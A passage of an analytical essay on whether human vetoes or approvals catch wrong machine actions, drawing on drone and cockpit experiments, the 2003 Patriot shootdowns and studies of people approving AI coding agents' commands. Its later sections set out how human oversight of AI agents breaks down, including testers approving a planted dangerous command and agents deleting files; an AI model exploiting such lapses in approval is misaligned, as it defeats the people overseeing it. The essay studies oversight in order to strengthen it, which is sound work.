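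Cummings and Mitchell say their experiment conflicts with Ruff's because the active group, which they regard as closest to management by consent, performed worst. But the computer gave that group advice about the timetable, such as which attack to postpone, and the operators armed and fired by hand. Under management by consent, the operator approves the attack itself, so a bad result for scheduling advice is weak evidence about that approach.

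The form of the advice also caused trouble. The active display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, up to 15 minutes ahead, and operators could ask headquarters to postpone an attack. Headquarters almost always agreed if the request came 15 minutes early and never agreed at the last moment. Operators kept asking anyway, and in trying to perfect the whole timetable they neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, judged the highlighting too distracting, replaced it, and added a bar showing how likely headquarters was to grant a request.

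Their next experiment compared two new, very similar-looking displays that both showed operators the consequences of postponing an attack. Operators performed better with the version that showed the consequences for one drone at a time. The version that combined the consequences for all four drones was no better than having no such display. Because two similar screens produced different results at the same level of automation, a difference between consent and exception in one simulator could also come partly from the screens.

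Cummings and Mitchell also object that the Ruff studies assigned a single level of automation to the whole job of supervising a drone, which involves keeping it in the air, choosing its route, and managing the mission and weapons. Consent may have helped with one part and hindered another. The MIT simulator always automated the flying and kept the route planning the same for everyone, so only the automated help with the mission and weapons varied.

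The ranking also depends on which errors a study counts. If the operator does not respond, an attack goes ahead under exception but not under consent. A score based mainly on targets destroyed will therefore tend to favour exception, while a count of wrong attacks will tend to favour consent. Wrong attacks usually deserve more weight when the system is a weapon. For an AI agent sorting files that it can easily restore, missed work may matter more.

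Requiring the operator's consent can also fail. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues in which armed drones proposed plans that the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept many of them automatically, even though they had to press a button for each one. The drones killed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

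### Changing the length of the window

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened with a longer or shorter window. *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure* (Liu, Ghatas and colleagues, 2017) tested two lengths. Twenty-four students at an aeronautical university supervised a simulated drone that stopped at ten places to take pictures. In each picture, software drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as targets. The student could accept, correct or reject the boxes. If the student did nothing for 5 seconds in some runs, or 10 seconds in others, the software accepted its own boxes.

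The software was right 40% or 80% of the time, and the students didn't know which. Each student spent about seven minutes on each of the four combinations, while also watching for intruding aircraft, responding to proposed route changes and monitoring warning lights.

| Window | Software correct | Average response time | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40% | 2.38 seconds | 84.9% |
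| 10 seconds | 40% | 2.51 seconds | 86.0% |
| 5 seconds | 80% | 2.39 seconds | 85.5% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 2.84 seconds | 77.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that students were significantly more accurate with the shorter window, and suggest that 10 seconds was long enough for their attention to drift. The averages in the table don't support this. Recalculating the variation due to each factor from the four averages gives the published figures only if the labels for window length and software reliability are swapped. The mix-up affects the tests of both accuracy and response time.

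With the labels corrected, students were significantly faster with the 5-second window than with the 10-second one (2.39 seconds against 2.68, p = 0.001). Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two windows, at 85% with 5 seconds and 82% with 10 (p = 0.069). Unexpectedly, they were significantly more accurate with the poor software (85%) than with the good software (82%, p = 0.016).

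In the only direct comparison here, accuracy did not fall when the window was halved to 5 seconds. But that was still about twice as long as the students typically took, so the shorter window can't have cut off many of them. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks that take longer. Liu and colleagues chose the two window lengths based on earlier experiments, including work by Liu, Peterson and colleagues in *Effect of Time Pressure and Target Uncertainty on Human Operator Performance*, and not by measuring how long this task takes.

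Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to identify the state of a system from a display and measured how long each person took without a deadline. They then set time limits at 100%, 50% and 25% of each person's average. Even the longest limit was tighter, relative to the time people needed, than Liu and colleagues' 5-second window appears to have been. How well people performed under these limits depended on the type of display and on how uncertain the case was. The participants had no machine decision to veto, but the same method would suit a veto experiment because it would show the time limit at which performance starts to fall.

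The accuracy figures from the 2017 experiment also combine the two errors that matter most in judging a veto, letting a wrong answer through and changing a right one. Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility that when time ran out, the software moved on without recording the student's silence as a wrong decision. If so, the figures omit the failures that a short window would cause.

The students' supervision helped much more when the software was less accurate. With software that was right 40% of the time, they reached about 85%. With software that was right 80% of the time, they reached about 82%, little better than the software alone, assuming the two percentages measure the same thing. They must have either missed many of its mistakes or introduced new ones by vetoing correct answers.

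Other research suggests that a short deadline makes people defer to the machine. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that people with plenty of time tended to ignore advice from a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the advice more and did as well as the aid or better. The later study found this benefit only when the target was hard to find. In a veto system, the same tendency would lead people to cancel fewer correct actions, but also fewer wrong ones. A designer who looked only at average accuracy could take that for an improvement.

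The case against very short windows therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence, chiefly the time drivers need to understand a traffic scene. That evidence is good enough to rule out a window shorter than the time a task requires. Neither it nor the drone experiments show how many more wrong actions get through when a window shrinks from 30 seconds to 10. In *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty*, for example, Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi kept the window for judging images at 5 seconds while they changed other conditions.

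All these experiments also presented wrong actions far more often than a working system should. Liu and colleagues' software was wrong in at least one picture out of five, and headquarters in the MIT simulator withdrew two or three targets in half an hour. The supervisor of an air-defence battery or an AI coding agent may see hundreds of correct actions between two wrong ones, and may have been on duty for hours. People generally become worse at spotting a fault as it becomes rarer, so real supervisors with the same time and information would probably make more errors than participants did in these short sessions.

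## Why do people let wrong actions pass when they have time to stop them?

People can let a wrong action through even when the machine waits for their approval. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The researchers planted a conflict in every descent. Pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused.

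Some of the clearances were themselves wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Other clearances made sense, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the job in an unexpected way. Pilots were particularly poor at noticing these faults in execution, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

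A change of runway shows why it is hard to notice when automation does more than the pilot asked. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that when a pilot selects a different runway, the Boeing 757's flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the approach. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. The pilot checks that the new runway has loaded and doesn't think to look for missing altitudes.

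Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting its actions. Requiring a click to consent solves neither problem, because even a conscientious pilot can check the wrong thing before clicking. The experiment had no veto group, so it can't show whether consent is safer than a veto. The pilots also met a conflict in every descent, far more often than in normal flying.

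AI agents create the same difficulty when a command does more than it appears to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script, setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

### Accepting the machine's answer

In Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to pilots' poor detection. Automation bias, the usual explanation for such misses, therefore doesn't fit the pilots neatly. They may have deferred more to the controller who gave the order than to the computer that carried it out. A weapon operator could similarly trust headquarters' target list while doubting the software.

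Results from experiments with trainee officers are also mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

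Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's switched to the wrong one. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because the totals behind it match the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

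The cadets' low error rate may not carry over to a veto. They committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, and their own answer stood if they did nothing, whereas a supervisor with a veto sees the machine's choice first, and that choice stands unless the supervisor acts. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't measure failures to act when no system raised an alert.

In Australia, 81 trainee officers watched filmed scenes through a simulated gun sight and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some scenes carried AI-style labels, which were sometimes wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often participants made the right decision (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In a second round with 27 of the participants, the researchers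 darkened and blurred the footage to try to make them rely more on the labels, and again found no significant effect.

This experiment is weak evidence that labels have no influence. In one type of blurred scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. That 17-point gap wasn't statistically significant, so an experiment of this size could miss a large effect. The participants could also see the person directly, whereas an air-defence operator may see only a computer-drawn symbol.

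People also let errors pass when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Pressing cancel is easy, but having to justify the decision or replan the mission afterwards is the same kind of disincentive for a supervisor.

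### Checking less after a run of correct actions

A machine's good record gives its supervisor a reason to check less. In a US Air Force simulator, participants assigned new photography tasks to several drones and then rerouted them. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that participants seemed to become complacent when the automation did more of the work. For instance, they missed a routing error after a series of trials in which the automation had been reliable. When participants did more of the steps themselves, their performance depended less on the automation's reliability.

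Ruff and Calhoun give no miss rate, so their result can't show how quickly complacency builds up. Participants in an earlier experiment in the same programme behaved in the opposite way, taking longer over routing when automation was high because they were checking an imperfect aid. People evidently still check highly automated systems if they have reason to doubt them.

A broader review supports the link with reliability. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's 2016 finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. The errors that a more reliable machine still makes may therefore be more likely to get through.

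This doesn't make an unreliable machine safer. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. If a better machine makes only 5 errors but its supervisor becomes complacent and catches 40%, 3 get through. That is fewer than before, but a designer who assumed the supervisor would still catch 80% would have expected only 1.

### Losing track of work the machine does

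Someone who leaves work to a machine may no longer know enough to judge that work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people carried out a control task with different amounts of automation. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

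Olson reports a similar problem with a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some were slow to stop it because they thought the autopilot was faulty and tried to diagnose it.

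Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. In the 1999 control-task experiment, participants had more awareness and less workload when the computer chose between options. Olson cites research suggesting that pilots may follow the overall route better when they don't have to handle every detail. But to veto a wrong action, a supervisor needs to keep up with the facts that would reveal it is wrong. A drone operator may know where all four aircraft are and still not know that headquarters has withdrawn one target.

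### Searching less under time pressure

A countdown can make people search less thoroughly even when they have enough time to check. A review of decision-making under time pressure, summarized by Olson, found that people use less information or examine it less deeply, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to settle on one strategy. Checking the most important source first makes sense, but a supervisor who stops there will miss an error that shows up only in another source.

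The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 faced this kind of pressure near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, after accepting an unexpected change of approach. They meant to fly towards a navigation point called Rozo but entered "R", which the computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá. Olson reports that they took almost a minute to realize that the aircraft was heading in nearly the opposite direction. The aircraft then hit a mountain. Time pressure and uncertainty about the aircraft's position both contributed to the delay. Olson attributes the uncertainty partly to the automation, which had removed some navigation information from the displays after the change in navigation points.

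Research doesn't consistently show that time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, calls the earlier evidence ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Pressure can make people defer to a machine, but it can also make them stick to their first impression. The pilots' results are better evidence that pressure makes people miss conflicts than that it makes them trust computers.

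### Rare errors discourage vetoes

Olson notes that people are relatively poor monitors and often miss critical events. But even an alert supervisor has a reason to veto less often when errors are rare.

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are wrong. A supervisor catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly cancels 5% of the other 995. That produces 4 correct vetoes and about 50 false ones, so only 4 of about 54 vetoes are right, or 7%. In general,

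*share of vetoes that are right = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong actions that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of right actions that they cancel.

The supervisor in this example is fairly good at telling right from wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, the same person would make 160 correct vetoes and 40 false ones, so 80% of the vetoes would be right. People therefore have more reason to veto in a laboratory experiment with frequent errors than in a reliable system, because their vetoes are more likely to be right.

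When errors are rare, the supervisor makes about 12 false vetoes for every correct one. Colleagues complain about delays, commanders ask why a valid target escaped, and the supervisor learns that most suspicions are wrong. A simple accuracy score would make this worse, because the careful supervisor is right on about 949 of the 1,000 actions, while someone who never vetoes is right on 995.

The supervisor may respond by demanding stronger evidence before cancelling. A standard model from signal detection theory shows what this costs. It assumes that the evidence against right and wrong actions forms two bell curves of equal width, and that the supervisor vetoes when the evidence exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold gives these results:

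| Right actions cancelled | Wrong actions caught, out of 5 | False vetoes | Vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 50 | 7% |
| 1% | 2.8 | 10 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |

This supervisor has to let nearly three-quarters of the wrong actions through for most of their vetoes to be right. Anyone who tries to avoid false alarms will let more wrong actions through, even if they aren't lazy and don't trust the machine too much.

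The original 54 vetoes did more good than harm if letting a wrong action through is more than about 12 times as bad as cancelling a right one. Deleting a company's database is easily that much worse than a false veto that delays a programmer by one minute. Shooting down an airliner would also be that much worse than a false veto that only delayed a strike, but not necessarily that much worse than one that let a missile hit a ship full of people.

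### What users of AI agents do

The best current data on routine approvals come from coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run commands on a computer. Many ask permission before each action, which is management by consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

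A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If only 5 commands in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Users may also reject plans in which they have found no error because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated harmless requests wear down attention, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

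The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but they didn't know what was being measured. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere. A weapon crew, for example, would have more training and far more at stake. But the study shows that an approval click can give little protection even when the action on screen is plainly dangerous.

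Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said the same. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

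The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The survey also doesn't show how many of the approved actions were wrong. Its clearest result is that people who check the finished code carefully don't always check the commands that produce it as carefully, and some of those commands can delete files or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

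Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let its coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

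Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but someone who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting, so the two groups have different reasons to press stop. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data come from one company's products and exclude wrong actions that nobody stopped. Running an agent with a stop button is also a looser arrangement than management by exception.

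*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of file problems caused by agents. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative requests in 31, with some reports in both groups. Because people submit reports when something has gone wrong, these numbers show common causes of failure but not how often agents fail.

### How much the proposed remedies help

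Asking supervisors to be more suspicious would lower their threshold for a veto, so they would catch more wrong actions but also cancel more right ones. Better evidence can help them catch more wrong actions and cancel fewer right ones. If the supervisor in the example still caught 4 wrong actions but cancelled only 0.5% of the right ones, 4 of every 9 vetoes would stop a wrong action, instead of 4 of every 54.

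#### Displays

People can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Olson recommends showing changes through colour, sound or graphics, and showing why the automation is acting as well as what it is doing.

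There is more evidence for the problem these recommendations address than for the recommendations themselves. Olson and Sarter compared graphic and text displays, but in summarizing the results, Olson lists conflict type, time pressure and trust as influences on detection and does not mention the display. For a veto, the most useful display would put the proposed action next to the fact most likely to contradict it, such as the latest target list.

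Programmers have a similar tool, the diff, which shows line by line what has changed. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs more often were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. The associations were modest, and careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. A diff also can't show what a command will do outside the code.

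#### Explanations and deciding first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI advice, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A persuasive paragraph about why a target is hostile could therefore increase a supervisor's over-reliance, while a link to the radar track might reduce it if the supervisor can read the track in time.

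Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. The method requires that the person has time and can answer the question independently. An operator could judge whether an aircraft is hostile before seeing the computer's classification, but could hardly predict each of several hundred commands from a coding agent. The supervisor also has to do part of the job again, which limits how many actions one person can handle.

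#### Training

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but this doesn't show that training caused the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets knew more about AI and scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, though the difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both. The two groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

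People check more when an aid's accuracy varies, which is a clear reason to include machine failures in training. Olson proposes letting pilots practise on desktop computers with scenarios that show where the automation fails. But he doesn't measure how much such practice helps, and none of the experiments above tested it directly. One of his results suggests that training may wear off. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation mishandled a clearance, perhaps because they had forgotten their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to replace it.

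Hearing about failures doesn't seem to make people review actions more carefully. In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, knowing about such problems probably doesn't make people careless.

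#### A second person

Adding another reviewer may help less than it seems. Airlines have a second pilot confirm what the first entered into the computer, but Olson reports that this catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the aircraft and its surroundings in much the same way. He suggests also drawing on controllers and dispatchers, who work from different information.

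## What happened when weapon crews had seconds to intervene?

US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. One battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, and the crew fired at it, apparently approving the computer's mistake. Eleven days later, according to the most detailed account, an officer gave an order that he thought would only prepare a battery to fire, but the battery fired automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

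### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and its automatic mode is management by exception. John Hawley describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system, most recently as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. In automatic mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight but has few other ways to influence what the computer does.

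The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley thinks apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. He warned it about the risks in 1992.

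There is still a serious case for automatic firing. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, accepted that crews would need it under heavy missile attack. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month.

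### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the missile hit it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

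The crew checked the symbol by interrogating the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded signal automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would have disabled both types.

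The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of the computer.

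The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry describes this crew as fully trained, but says that the training covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users, reports that earlier tests had revealed classification errors. The Army didn't include this information in operator training, which relied on rote drills. The Army's board of inquiry later called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

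The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The battery's mode is less clear. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide whether to engage, which describes an approval, but it doesn't name the mode. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, since he writes that commanders *kept* Patriot in that mode after the accident. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". These accounts may be compatible, because automatic mode may have covered only ballistic missiles. Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the Tornado's symbol was for a different kind of missile.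 The crew therefore probably approved the launch.

### How long the crew had

To support its five-second minimum, ARI says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry says they had about a minute. The figures may differ partly because they cover different intervals.

| Account | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| British inquiry | About 1 minute | Deciding whether to engage |
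| FlightGlobal | Less than 1 minute | Deciding whether to engage |
| Hawley's 2007 report | Less than 10 seconds | The "engagement decision" |
| ARI | Less than 10 seconds | Detection to impact |

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a longer paper making the same proposal, attributes its figure to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, which doesn't contain it. The likely source is Hawley's 2007 report, which mentions the Tornado as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Cummings gives a similar figure in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). She writes, citing a 2003 document from an Army air defence command, that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and she calls the system management by exception. She applies this to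 both shootdowns without separating them.

ARI's version is hard to reconcile with FlightGlobal's report that the battery destroyed the Tornado from 25 kilometres away. To cover that distance in ten seconds, the missile would have had to average 2.5 kilometres per second, about seven times the speed of sound. That is well above the speeds usually given for Patriot missiles. Even at that speed, the flight would have taken all ten seconds, leaving the crew no time to detect the aircraft or decide anything.

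About a minute is the better estimate of the time available, because the British board had witness statements from both countries and its figure refers to this crew's decision. Hawley's ten-second figure deserves some weight, since his team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, but it is more plausible as the time for a decision than as the time from detection to impact. The minute might run from the symbol's first appearance, for example, and the ten seconds from a later prompt to fire. Nobody has published how much of the available time the crew used.

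A minute is twelve times ARI's proposed minimum. The Tornado case is therefore a better example of a crew that had some time but little reason to doubt the computer and few ways to check it than of a crew that made a mistake because it had only seconds to think.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which in effect added a default-to-hold step to a default-to-execute system.

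On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when Patriot showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. To prepare for an engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had its own seeker, but there was no missile to find, and it hit one of the F/A-18s, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

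On this account, the Patriot fired because nobody stopped it, and the director, who was best placed to stop it, didn't realize that his order had set it off. Hawley says the director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot in the heat of the moment. He could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't. Hawley thinks the board was unfair and judged him with hindsight.

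Central Command's account sounds more like a mistaken approval. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did another battery seconds later. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

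The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more convincing on this point because it explains how the order led to the launch. Central Command's public summary may have described the "ready" order by its result, the launch. Still, Hawley's fullest public version appeared 14 years after the event, and the American investigation reports that could settle this are not public.

The agreement between the batteries may have been very weak evidence that their reports were correct. MIT Technology Review describes a hypothesis by Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had studied Patriot's performance in the 1991 war. He suggested that nearby batteries picked up each other's radar signals, and that the resulting false targets became matched with real aircraft. If so, the batteries that seemed to confirm each other's reports were causing each other's errors.

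### What more time would have changed

A delay alone would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the weapon crew had waited longer before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

The delay would have helped because the Tornado's flight path was about to change, giving the crew new evidence. Without that change, they would have spent the extra time looking at the same symbol, still with no IFF reply. They could have tried to reach headquarters by radio relay, but this would have helped only if someone there knew where the Tornado was. Other fixes would have worked without requiring the crew to risk waiting. The inquiry found that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented both the wrong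 classification and the shot. It also called for tighter classification criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

In the F/A-18 case, extra time before the "ready" order wouldn't have helped the director understand what the order did. A veto window after the order might have, if his screen had shown that a launcher was about to fire. But he still believed that a ballistic missile was on its way, so he might not have cancelled the launch.

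Even good evidence can be hard to use in the time available. In another case where people decided to fire, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Cummings explains that the ship's controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during combat. A display that showed the airliner was climbing might have helped them more than another ten seconds.

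Identification and communications were also weak when USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in the Middle East. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports on a Navy investigation that included the shootdown. The ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A radar aircraft that could have provided an independent check was also having trouble. The Navy blamed misidentification under pressure combined with these failures, so this also looks more like a wrong approval than a missed veto.

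Taking away crews' authority to fire can prevent mistaken shootdowns, but it can also delay the response to real missiles. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission to engage a ballistic missile would often come too late. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

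### How often crews fail to stop a wrong shot

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, but that is only about one error for every 20,500 coalition sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a system that very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile could be wrong in a large share of the times it fired.

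A crew that knew this would have had good reason to question each proposed shot. With errors in 2 of 11 engagements, a veto is far more likely to be right than in the earlier example of 5 errors in 1,000 actions. The Patriot crews were learning to trust the computer in conditions where trust was least justified. But eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

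Neither figure shows how good the crews were at stopping wrong shots. There would have been two shootdowns whether Patriot had wrongly marked 100 friendly aircraft as missiles and crews had held fire on 98, or it had marked only two and crews had stopped neither shot. Investigators write long reports about shootdowns, but uneventful engagements and correct cancellations seldom leave a public record. Accidents can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for, such as the unintended effect of the "ready" order, but they can't show what share of wrong actions a veto stops.

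There were probably more than two wrong classifications. FlightGlobal reports that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar in March 2003 after the battery targeted the aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson as saying that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in a 2002 exercise. Hawley called similar errors "all-too-frequent" in a later test of software meant to fix the 2003 problems.

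Exercises are better than accidents for measuring how often crews fail, because the organizers know which aircraft are friendly and can count the shots that crews stop. But exercises may include more difficult cases than normal operations, so their error rates don't transfer directly to combat.

### Ukraine and Gaza

Recent reports describe a different pressure on human judgement in Ukraine, where AI can propose more targets than one person could examine properly. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide how to use the available munitions, so this is management by consent.

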